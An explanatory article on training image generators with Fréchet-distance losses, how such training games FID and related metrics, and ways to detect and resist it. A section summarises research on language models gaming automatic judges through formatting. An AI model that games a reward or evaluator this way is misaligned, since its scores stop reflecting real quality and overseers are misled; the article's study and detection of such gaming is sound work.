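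FD-loss can also turn a slow generator into a fast one. JiT-L normally needs 50 denoising steps and has an FID of 2.59. After a single step, its images are close to noise, with an FID of 291.59. Training the one-step version on Inception features reduced its FID to 0.77, better than the original's, but its FDr6 was worse (12.86 versus 10.73). Adding SigLIP and MAE features gave an FID of 0.85 and an FDr6 of 3.29. The mismatch between FID and FDr6 was larger for the smaller JiT-B. Its one-step version, trained on Inception features, had a much better FID than the original (0.76 versus 3.71) but a much worse FDr6 (22.48 versus 15.65).

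The reference images affected the style of the outputs. Yang and colleagues trained two one-step versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, using SigLIP, Inception and MAE statistics. One version used statistics from 3 million images, mostly realistic photographs, and tended to produce photographic pictures. The other used statistics from 60,000 stylised images made by GPT-4o and produced pictures that looked more like illustrations. A mean and a covariance matrix for each network were evidently enough to convey an overall style.

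Feature statistics of images alone don't capture which image belongs with which prompt. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) points out that FD-loss matches the overall distribution of images, not the distribution for each condition. In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the difference by using another distance to turn FLUX.2 [klein], a four-step text-to-image model, into a one-step model. Matching the images alone made them follow their prompts less closely and didn't improve their quality. Matching the features of images and captions together gave a score of 0.826 on GenEval, a test of how well images follow prompts, compared with 0.794 for the four-step original.

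### A deliberate stress test

Yang and colleagues also tried to maximise Inception-based scores. Besides FID, they optimised the Inception Score, which is high when the Inception network assigns each image confidently to one class and the images together cover many classes. They trained pMF-B with a learning rate 100 times the usual one.

The resulting generator had an Inception Score of 660, nearly three times the 232 of real validation images. Its FID was 2.09, better than the original model's 3.31. But FDr6 rose from 13.70 to 50.66, and the images had unnatural colours and obvious artifacts. Other early runs also produced poor images, despite FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1 and Inception Scores between 500 and 900.

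This experiment shows that a good FID can accompany very bad images, but it doesn't represent ordinary FD-loss training because it used the Inception Score and an extreme learning rate. The Inception Score has no reference population, so it doesn't stop a generator from producing images that are more recognisable than real photographs. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the score from that of the learning rate. With the usual learning rate and no Inception Score, training on Inception features improved all six ratios for pMF-B.

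### Which images people preferred

Since FDr6 is another automatic score that training could exploit, Yang and colleagues also had people compare images. In each trial, a voter saw two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class, without knowing their source, and chose the one with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. Seventeen participants cast 2,929 valid votes.

Voters preferred the fine-tuned models to the originals in all three generator families, including JiT, where the fine-tuned model used one step and the original used 50. The fine-tuned version of pMF-H, the largest pMF model, did best of the generators tested against real photographs, but voters still chose the photographs more often.

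This is the best evidence that optimising feature statistics can produce real improvements and not just better scores. All the fine-tuned models in the study were trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE together, so the study did not test whether people would prefer models trained on Inception features alone. Only 17 people voted, about 172 times each. They were asked about fidelity, and nine images from one class show little about whether a generator covers the whole class.

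### Fréchet hacking

In August 2026, Gao and colleagues coined the term "Fréchet hacking" for cases where the optimised distance keeps improving while the images, or the distances on other features, get worse. They reported two measurements of it to motivate their adversarially learned features.

One experiment left the pMF-B generator unchanged and optimised a single noise pattern, added to every image, only to minimise FID. The pattern lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56 but covered the images with visible high-frequency noise. The whole gain was spurious because the generator had not improved.

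The other measurement came from ordinary FD-loss training, in which Gao and colleagues trained JiT-B on Inception features and compared the model at 50,000 and 75,000 steps. The Inception ratio improved by 29.4%, while the CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%. This result is more relevant to developers because nobody designed the change to exploit the metric. But it comes from one run of one model, and the rise in the CLIP ratio is modest. In Yang and colleagues' 50-epoch run with pMF-B (about 62,500 steps), training on Inception features lowered the CLIP ratio by about 10%. JiT's learning rate was ten times as high, which may partly explain the difference.

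A third result in the same paper is more likely due to unstable training or inaccurate running statistics than to Fréchet hacking, which it resembles. When Gao and colleagues trained JiT-B for longer on SigLIP, Inception and MAE features, FID rose from 1.00 to 1.71 and FDr6 from 5.53 to 7.70. The average ratio they report for the three networks not used in training rose only from 8.45 to 8.63, so the average for the other three must have risen from 2.61 to 6.77. Hacking should improve the distances being optimised, but here they got much worse.

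### Missing features and missing statistics

A generator can have a good Fréchet distance and still produce bad images for two reasons. The features may not respond to a flaw, just as sentence length can't distinguish "budget" repeated twenty times from a real 20-word sentence. Or the features may respond, but their means and covariances may not reveal the difference, as with the batch of 12-word and 28-word sentences, whose flaw would show up in a histogram of lengths.

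The developer needs a different feature network if features are missing, or a better way to compare the existing features if statistics are missing.

Neither measurement by Gao and colleagues establishes their claim that fixed feature networks are to blame. Adding the noise pattern lowered FID, so the Inception features did respond to it, and their mean and covariance moved closer to those of real images. The full distribution of Inception features might have moved further away, but the experiment didn't measure it.

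The disagreement between Inception and CLIP is also ambiguous, because a flaw that changes the mean of the CLIP features may also be present in the Inception features, in a form that their mean and covariance don't capture. Suppose a developer checks the batch of 12-word and 28-word sentences with a new feature, which is 1 if a sentence has between 13 and 27 words and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0 for the batch and about 0.65 for real news, which reveals the problem even though the feature is calculated from sentence length alone.

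A better test keeps the features fixed and changes only how the distributions are compared. Feng and colleagues did this with a toy problem in which the data form a spiral inside a 64-dimensional space. They trained the generator on the coordinates themselves, so the features lost no information. With the Fréchet distance, the generator didn't learn to trace the spiral at any batch size, because a mean and a covariance can't describe that shape. With a Gaussian kernel and a good estimate of the real distribution, it followed the curve closely. Leaving out statistics can therefore ruin training even when the features are complete, at least for a shape as unusual as a spiral.

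Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with real images. They described the Inception features with a mixture of several Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance, rather than a single Gaussian. They fit the mixture to the real features in advance, then divided each generated batch among the Gaussians in the same proportions as the real data and matched each part separately. In all the runs below, they fine-tuned pMF-B on Inception features for ten epochs.

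| Description of the feature distribution | Distance between distributions | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian (FD-loss) | Wasserstein | 13.05 |
| Mixture of 4 Gaussians | Wasserstein | 11.33 |
| Individual samples | Wasserstein | 12.58 |
| One Gaussian | KL divergence | 12.73 |
| Mixture of 16 Gaussians | KL divergence | 11.32 |
| Individual samples | KL divergence | 12.29 |

With the same features, replacing a single Gaussian with a mixture cut FDr6 by 11% to 13%, so some of the problem comes from statistics that a single Gaussian misses. Comparing individual samples keeps even more information in principle but helped less. A richer description is therefore useful only if it can be estimated well from the images available in training.

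Changing the features had a larger effect. In Yang and colleagues' longer runs, replacing Inception with SigLIP cut FDr6 by 46%, from 10.81 to 5.85, even though features were still compared only by their mean and covariance. The gap is wide, but the comparison between the two studies is rough because they trained for different lengths of time.

Another experiment by Feng and colleagues provides the most direct evidence for missing features. They trained a generator on DINOv2 features alone, using a Gaussian kernel, which isn't limited to means and covariances. They then measured the remaining difference with a sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares the full distributions of features along many directions. The distance fell from 1.81 to 1.01, on a scale where real validation images score 1. Some generated images, such as those of a lizard, became hard to tell from photographs, but typewriters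 still had implausible key layouts.

The DINOv2 features may not respond to the layout of the keys. Even if they do, an error confined to typewriters would hardly affect the distance, because it covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once. A comparison of real and generated typewriters alone would help to show whether the features respond to the layout.

Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues had already raised both problems in their 2024 critique of FID, *Rethinking FID*. They argued that Inception features are too limited for modern images because the network learned from about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They also showed that the features don't follow a Gaussian distribution. To illustrate the second point, they pulled four clusters of points further apart while keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance from the original Gaussian stayed at zero, while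 a kernel distance rose steadily.

They then compared a text-to-image model called Muse with a version that stopped refining its images early. Raters preferred the full model's images for 92.5% of prompts and the early-stopped model's for 6.9%, but the full model had the worse FID, 21.40 against 18.42. In a separate test, corrupting a fifth of the tokens that encode each image visibly distorted the images but improved FID from 21.40 to 18.02. This result anticipated the noise-pattern one, but involved no optimisation.

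Jayasumana and colleagues' score, which combines CLIP features with a Gaussian kernel, agreed with the raters. Because it differs from FID in both the features and the comparison, its success doesn't show which change mattered. They also tried KID, which applies a polynomial kernel to the Inception features, and it made the same mistake as FID. This suggests that the features caused the mistake, but it isn't conclusive, because a polynomial kernel also compares only a limited set of averages.

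Some disagreements between FID and human judgement come from neither problem. In the case Lee and Kim examined, extra sampling steps moved the images' compositions further from those of the COCO photographs, and a gap in composition also appears in DINOv2 features. The images did become less like the reference population in this respect, and FID measured that correctly, but people who judge the images one at a time may still prefer them.

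Missing features seem to be the larger problem for generators trained on Inception statistics, but missing statistics may matter more when the features are better. Zhang and colleagues also trained larger models on SigLIP, Inception and MAE features. For these models, the mixture reduced FDr6 by 23% for pMF-H, from 1.89 to 1.45, and by 38% for JiT-H, from 2.65 to 1.64. FDr6 probably understates the benefit, because it too compares only means and covariances. A generator with the right mean and covariance in all six feature spaces would score close to zero, better than real photographs, even if its distribution in each space were wrong.

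## Countermeasures and tests for gaming

A developer can change the reward to make gaming harder, and can also test the trained generator for signs of it.

### Richer comparisons of the same features

A variance term costs almost nothing and penalises a constant output, but a generator can still match any finite list of averages with a few repeated outputs. A Gaussian kernel closes this gap for the feature it measures. A developer can also turn the kernel distance into a reward for single outputs, using the same calculus as for the squared distance between means:

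$$r(x)=2\left(E[k(x,y)]-E[k(x,x')]\right)$$

Here $y$ is a real example and $x'$ is another of the generator's outputs. An output's reward rises with its similarity to real examples and falls with its similarity to the other outputs in the batch.

Suppose the lengths of real news sentences follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 words and a standard deviation of 8, and the kernel is 8 words wide. The reward for a new sentence then depends on the other sentences in the batch.

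| Length of the new sentence | Reward if the others all have 20 words | Reward if the others all have 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | −0.59 | 1.41 |
| 28 words | −0.11 | 1.10 |
| 36 words | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 92 words | 0 | −1.21 |
| 100 words | 0 | −2.00 |
| 108 words | 0 | −1.21 |

A generator that has collapsed to writing only 20-word sentences now earns more for other lengths, whereas the reward based on means would be zero at every length. Very long sentences earn nothing extra, which also removes the incentive for extreme outputs.

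The right-hand column shows a new weakness. A generator stuck near 100 words gets the same reward for 92 words as for 108, so it gets no signal about whether to write shorter or longer sentences unless it occasionally writes a much shorter one. The squared distance between means would immediately give a higher reward for shorter sentences, so a developer may want both terms, or kernels of several widths.

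The right kernel width also depends on the flaw being tested for. Chen applied kernel tests to sets of 200 images with 128 features each. A kernel as wide as the median distance between images detected a shifted average in 85% of trials and a changed spread in 75%. A kernel about a sixth as wide detected altered non-linear relationships between features in 94% of trials but was weak at detecting the other two flaws.

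Some kernels add little protection against gaming. KID, the polynomial-kernel distance, compares only moments up to third order. Chen started with 512 images of noise and adjusted their pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception features were close to those of real photographs. The images remained unrecognisable, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a separate set of 512 real photographs (both figures are high because the sets are small). KID was practically zero for both sets.

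### More feature networks

In the FD-loss experiments of Yang and colleagues, training on several feature networks at once worked better than training on Inception alone. However, using several networks requires running each of them on every image at every training step.

Choosing the networks means deciding which differences matter. *HistoFID* (2026) compares networks for microscope images of tissue and finds that some are highly sensitive to changes in scanner or stain, while others are largely insensitive. Insensitivity to stain is useful for a developer who cares only about the tissue, but a generator trained on such features could get the colours wrong with little penalty. The choice of network can also change which generator ranks first. *HistoFID* therefore recommends dividing each distance by a baseline for that network, reporting results from more than one network, and reporting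 recall.

### Adversarial Fréchet distance

A fixed set of networks gives the generator a fixed target. Adversarial Fréchet distance (AdvFD), the method of Gao and colleagues, adds a network that changes during training. This network starts as a copy of Inception, and training alternates between two kinds of update:

1. The feature networks stay fixed while the generator takes a step that lowers the usual Fréchet distances on SigLIP, Inception and MAE features, plus a small multiple of the distance on the changing network's features.
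2. After every second generator step, the generator stays fixed while the changing network takes a step that increases its distance between real and generated images.

Whitening the features by their mean and covariance on real images stops the network from increasing the distance just by scaling them up. Replacing the features with linear combinations that keep the same information doesn't help either, so the network can increase the distance only by responding to different properties of the images. The protection is approximate, partly because the running mean and covariance lag slightly behind the network.

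In the news example, a changing feature can help even though the formula still compares only means and covariances. The generator writes only 12-word and 28-word sentences, so a network could learn a feature that marks whether a sentence has 13 to 27 words. After whitening, the Fréchet distance on this feature is about 2.9, and the generator can reduce it by writing sentences of ordinary length.

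AdvFD lowered FDr6 on one-step image generators by 38.0% for JiT-L and 32.1% for JiT-H compared with FD-loss. The table splits FDr6 into the three networks used in training and the three held-out networks, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP.

| Generator and method | FID | Average ratio, training networks | Average ratio, held-out networks | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-L, FD-loss | 0.77 | 1.02 | 5.46 | 3.24 |
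| JiT-L, AdvFD | 0.73 | 0.82 | 3.20 | 2.01 |
| JiT-H, FD-loss | 0.75 | 0.86 | 4.44 | 2.65 |
| JiT-H, AdvFD | 0.72 | 0.67 | 2.93 | 1.80 |
| pMF-H, FD-loss | 0.77 | 1.09 | 2.69 | 1.89 |
| pMF-H, AdvFD | 0.74 | 0.98 | 2.50 | 1.74 |
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The held-out distances also fell, so AdvFD did more than move the errors to where the training networks don't measure them. It reduced this kind of gaming but did not end it. JiT-H with AdvFD scores better than real photographs on the training networks, but its distance on the held-out networks is nearly three times that of real photographs. Its held-out ratio was about five times its training ratio under FD-loss and is still more than four times under AdvFD.

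It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the movement. When Gao and colleagues froze the extra Inception network on the smaller JiT-B, FDr6 rose from 5.53 to 11.02. But the average ratio on the three training networks must have risen from 2.6 to 13.3, so this run failed at its own objective and is a poor control. The Gaussian-mixture method of Zhang and colleagues, which makes a richer comparison of fixed features, started from the same FD-loss scores and reached a lower FDr6 than AdvFD on both JiT-H and pMF-H.

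Other kinds of learned feedback had mixed effects on JiT-B. FD-loss alone had a held-out ratio of 8.45, and AdvFD lowered it to 6.03. Adding a discriminator that scores small patches of each image raised the ratio to 8.90. Distribution matching distillation lowered it to 6.75, about 70% of AdvFD's improvement, but worsened FID from 1.00 to 1.77.

The changing network needs to start from trained values, and the adversarial distance needs a modest weight. Starting the network from random values gave an FDr6 of 5.69, slightly worse than FD-loss alone. Gao and colleagues think an untrained network finds low-level shortcuts for separating the images. Doubling the weight on the adversarial distance from its best value of 0.1 to 0.2 worsened FDr6 from 3.92 to 5.46.

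AdvFD adds computation during training but none when the finished generator makes images. It also leaves developers without a fixed measure of progress, because the adversarial distance can rise either when the generator gets worse or when the network finds a new difference between real and generated images. Developers therefore depend more on held-out measurements. All the tests used ImageNet images at 256 by 256 pixels, and the only evidence that people would prefer the results is selected examples.

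### Finding where a distance comes from

A developer can't tell from a single distance what is wrong. With the class-mean reward, the developer can read off the penalty for each feature, but the Fréchet distance also depends on correlations between features. Lee and Kim showed in October 2026 how to split the Fréchet distance exactly.

Let $T$ be the map that carries the Gaussian fitted to the real features onto the one fitted to the generated features with the least average squared movement. The directional Fréchet distance counts only the part of each move along a chosen direction $w$:

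$$FD(w)=E\left[\left(w^T(x-T(x))\right)^2\right]$$

These parts add up to the whole distance over a full set of perpendicular directions. Suppose a news generator's sentences average 28 words instead of 20, with the right spread. Its average word length has the right mean but half the right standard deviation. If the two features are uncorrelated, the standardised distance is $1+0.25=1.25$, and sentence length accounts for 80% of it.

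For neural-network features, Lee and Kim find the directions that contribute most. They then name each one by comparing it with directions built from groups of real images, such as cluttered scenes and single objects.

This is how they traced the rise in FID on COCO, which accompanied better ImageReward scores, to simpler compositions. As Stable Diffusion 1.5 went from 15 to 50 sampling steps, one direction out of 2,048 accounted for 66% of the rise, and the next two accounted for 3% and 2%. The link to composition is less certain than the 66% figure. A direction built only from simple and cluttered photographs, without using the generator's errors, accounted for 39% of the rise.

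Whether this change counts as an improvement depends on the reference population. Across six image collections, extra steps moved the average generated image in a similar direction. FID rose for COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, fell for two collections of faces, and hardly changed for a collection of highly rated images. A developer using FID to choose the number of steps could reach opposite conclusions depending on the collection.

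The split can also show that a known defect contributes little to the distance. In the protein example, 58% of the generated structures had no beta sheets, a common structural element. The direction that separates helix-rich proteins from sheet-rich ones accounted for only 5.5% of the distance, while a direction associated with overly regular structures accounted for 66%. Training on this distance would correct the excess regularity much more than it would restore the missing sheets.

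The same method helps choose a feature network for video. Lee and Kim made real clips flicker by blurring each frame differently. The main flicker direction accounted for 2% of the Fréchet distance with features from I3D, an action-recognition network, and 47% with features from VideoMAE-v2.

Directional distances can't reveal a flaw that the full distance misses. For example, the distance along sentence length is zero for the generator that writes 12-word and 28-word sentences.

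### Testing for differences that FID hides

A test for hidden differences has to use more than the mean and covariance. Chen proposed one in August 2026 called ZID, short for Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic. It works in four steps:

1. Measure how similar the real images are to one another, and how similar the generated images are to one another. ZID does this with a wide Gaussian kernel, a narrow one, and a ranking of each image's nearest neighbours.
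2. For each measure, calculate two numbers. One responds mainly to a shift between the sets, the other to a difference in how spread out they are.
3. Combine the six numbers into a score in which one large value can't be cancelled by the others.
4. Shuffle the labels "real" and "generated" at random, recalculate the score, and repeat 499 times. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the original score should look like one of the shuffled ones.

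ZID was 17.2 for the noise images with the good FID and 0.86 for the separate set of real photographs. None of the 499 shuffles produced a score as high as 17.2.

The sign of the spread measures can also distinguish collapse from excessive variety, which FID can't do. Chen varied the guidance setting of DiT-XL/2, which controls how strongly an image follows its class. FID was lowest at a setting of 2 and rose on both sides. By ZID, the images were too spread out at 1 and too uniform at 2, 4 and 8. At 8, precision was high, at 0.89, but recall fell to 0.025, so a developer who looked only at precision would have missed the collapse.

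The next table shows how often four tests detected a deliberate change to real CIFAR-10 features, with 200 images in each set. Chance alone would produce a detection rate of about 5%.

| Change | ZID | FID | KID | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every image moved 5% closer to the mean | 97% | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| Random noise added to the features | 68% | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Average shifted by 0.4 standard deviations along one direction | 91% | 67% | 97% | 11% |
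| Two of ten classes removed | 85% | 93% | 88% | 15% |

The classifier is a small neural network trained to tell the two sets apart and tested on images it hasn't seen. It does badly here, probably because 200 images per set are too few to split between training and testing. ZID is the best all-round choice in the table, but KID did better on the shifted average, and both FID and KID did better on the removed classes. A developer who already suspects a particular flaw may do better with a test designed for it.

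A significant result is also of limited use, because no current generator matches its reference exactly and a sensitive test will nearly always find a difference. With only 200 images, ZID detected a significant difference between a CIFAR-10 diffusion model and the real data at every setting tried. The size of the score is more useful. It fell from 6,442 with 5 sampling steps to 519 with 15 and 255 with 25. These scores are comparable only if the sample size and features stay the same.

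Chen also warns that the shuffling test isn't properly calibrated for the noise images, because the optimisation used the same real photographs as the test. A developer should therefore set aside some real examples and never use them to calculate the class statistics.

### Differences between training runs

Even a well-calibrated test on one trained generator doesn't show whether training another with the same settings would give the same result. For *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 copies of the image generator SiT-B/2, changing only the random seed. They calculated FID ten times for each copy, using a new set of images each time.

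FID averaged 34.74 and ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. The standard deviation was 0.44 between trained copies and 0.14 between image sets from one copy, so retraining changed FID about 3.2 times as much as generating new images. Papers that give an error bar usually include only the variation between image sets.

Most of the randomness came from the noise the training method adds at every step, followed by the starting parameters and the order of the data. Larger models and longer training didn't remove it. Across four model sizes and many stages of training, the standard deviation between copies was usually 1% to 2% of the average FID.

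Dufour and colleagues advise treating differences below about 1.3% as inconclusive, but that threshold is too low for comparing two single runs. If each run's score has a standard deviation of 1.3%, two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than 1.3% nearly half the time. A difference needs to exceed about 3.6% to be significant at the 5% level, which agrees with the 3% to 4% they suggest elsewhere in the paper.

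Developers can easily game FID by training the same generator design with different random seeds and reporting the best copy. With 25 copies, this would have improved on the average FID by about 3%. For the largest model, SiT-XL, the best copy's FID after 1 million steps matched the worst copy's after 2 million.

AdvFD's reductions in FDr6 on the JiT models are far too large to be explained by differences between random seeds, but its FID improvements of 4% on JiT-H and 5% on JiT-L are close to the threshold. The comparison is rough because the seed study trained SiT models from scratch, and fine-tuning runs that start from the same saved model may vary less.

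The obvious remedy is to train several copies and report the spread, which multiplies the training compute. Reducing sampling error takes additional compute. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) notes that removing FID's sampling bias often requires many generated images, which takes an extremely large amount of compute when developers repeat the evaluation throughout training.

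### Stress-testing the evaluator

Another approach is to alter an output and see whether the score changes for the right reason. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, did this for language models trained to please an automatic judge. They made some changes only to the format, such as turning paragraphs into bullet points, and others only to the content, such as paraphrasing. They then calculated

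$$G=\frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}}+\Delta_{\text{content}}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average drop in the judge's score after that kind of change. A high $G$ suggests that the output owes its score to formatting.

In one example, the judge gave a repetitive answer full of bullet points 8.2 out of 10, while people gave it 5.1. Changing the format lowered the judge's score by 0.31, and changing the content raised it by 0.12. For a good answer with a similar score, the drops were 0.08 for format and 0.15 for content, so $G$ was 0.35. The paper describes $G$ as lying between 0 and 1, but the formula gives 1.6 for the repetitive answer because changing the content raised the score. The paper also counts a paraphrase as a change of content, which is odd because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning and shouldn't lower the score much.

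Akter and colleagues combined this test with two others, one of which tracks whether the judge still agrees with people. On 1,200 human-labelled outputs, 74.2% of those the combined system flagged were cases of gaming, and it found 78.6% of all gaming cases. These overall figures equal the best of the eight results for individual tasks and judges, so typical performance is probably slightly lower.

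The full system scored 0.734 on a combined measure of both kinds of error, compared with 0.694 without the stress test. The stress test therefore helped, but most of the performance came from tracking agreement with people. The warning came a median of three checkpoints, out of ten, before people noticed a decline in quality. When the researchers tried to evade the test with full knowledge of how it works, the share of correct flags fell to 65.9%.

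A developer can apply the same idea to the class-mean reward in a few minutes. When length is the only feature, a real 20-word news sentence has a sample-level reward of 0. Adding eight filler words lowers the reward by 1, while shuffling the original words into nonsense leaves it unchanged, so $G$ is 1. $G$ is also 1 for "budget" repeated twenty times, so the test can't distinguish the real sentence from the repeated word. But it does show, without human labels, that this reward doesn't depend on meaning.

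### Checking the news generator

Suppose a developer has trained a news generator on class statistics and wants to know whether it games them. The developer collects 1,000 generated sentences and 1,000 real ones not used in training. The easiest check is a histogram of sentence lengths. The percentages below again assume that real lengths follow a bell curve with mean 20 and standard deviation 8.

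| Sentences | Up to 12 words | 13 to 27 words | 28 words or more | 18 to 22 words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real news | 17% | 65% | 17% | 25% |
| All of 20 words | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Half of 1 word, half of 39 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Half of 12 words, half of 28 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Two thirds of 20 words, the rest about 6 or 34 | 17% | 67% | 17% | 67% |

The three wide ranges expose the first three exploits but almost completely miss the last one, which also matches the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis. The narrower range reveals it easily, so the developer should plot each sentence length separately if there are enough sentences.

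A generator can pass the length histogram by repeating "budget" a realistic number of times. Developers can catch this with a held-out feature, one the reward doesn't use, such as the share of words in a sentence that repeat an earlier word. That share would be 95% for a 20-word sentence of "budget", far higher than in real news. A generator that shuffles the words of real sentences would pass both checks, but it would fail a check that counts how many adjacent word pairs occur in a news archive. Each held-out feature catches only the kind of flaw the developer thought to test for.

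With a classifier, the developer doesn't need to anticipate as much about how a generator will game the reward. The developer trains the classifier on half the real and generated sentences and measures its accuracy on the rest, where guessing would give 50%. The best possible classifier using only sentence length would be right at least 96% of the time for each of the four exploits in the table, because real news sentences have many lengths that these generators never produce. A classifier that uses the whole text could also detect repeated or shuffled words.

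A classifier has more trouble detecting mild collapse. If the generator's sentence lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.6 words instead of 8, the classifier can be at most 51.2% accurate. The developer would typically need about 4,400 test sentences to show that this is better than guessing, but only about 500 to detect the difference by comparing the standard deviations directly.

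High accuracy can also come from a harmless difference. If the real sentences end with a space and the generated ones don't, the classifier can be right every time without learning anything about the writing. The developer should remove such differences, retrain the classifier and look at the sentences it identifies most easily.

People are the best judges of whether a sentence makes sense, but they are also the most expensive. If they saw one sentence at a time, they would reject the repeated "budget" but accept a fluent 20-word sentence, even if the generator wrote only 20-word sentences. They should therefore also compare whole pages of generated and real sentences. The next table assumes that people see single sentences and that the classifier has plenty of training text.

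| Exploit | Length histogram | Held-out features | Classifier | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent sentences, all of 20 words | Yes | If related to length | Yes | No |
| Half of 1 word, half of 39 | Yes | If related to length | Yes | Probably |
| Fluent sentences of 12 or 28 words | Yes | If related to length | Yes | No |
| Fluent sentences of about 6, 20 or 34 words | With narrow ranges | If related to length | Yes | No |
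| "Budget" repeated, with realistic lengths | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 68 real sentences repeated in the right proportions | Not reliably | Not reliably | Yes | No |
| News and court judgments swapped | Only class by class | Only class by class | Only if it knows the requested class | Only if they know the requested class |

A generator can match the averages of 67 features by repeating a small set of real sentences. Counting duplicates is a simpler way to detect this than training a classifier, because 1,000 outputs would contain at most 68 different sentences.

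The checks lose value if the developer keeps retraining until the generator passes them, because they then become part of the objective. The developer should therefore keep one set of features and real examples unused until the final evaluation. A generator that writes fluent, varied reports of events that never happened could pass every check in the table, so a developer who needs true reports has to verify the facts separately.
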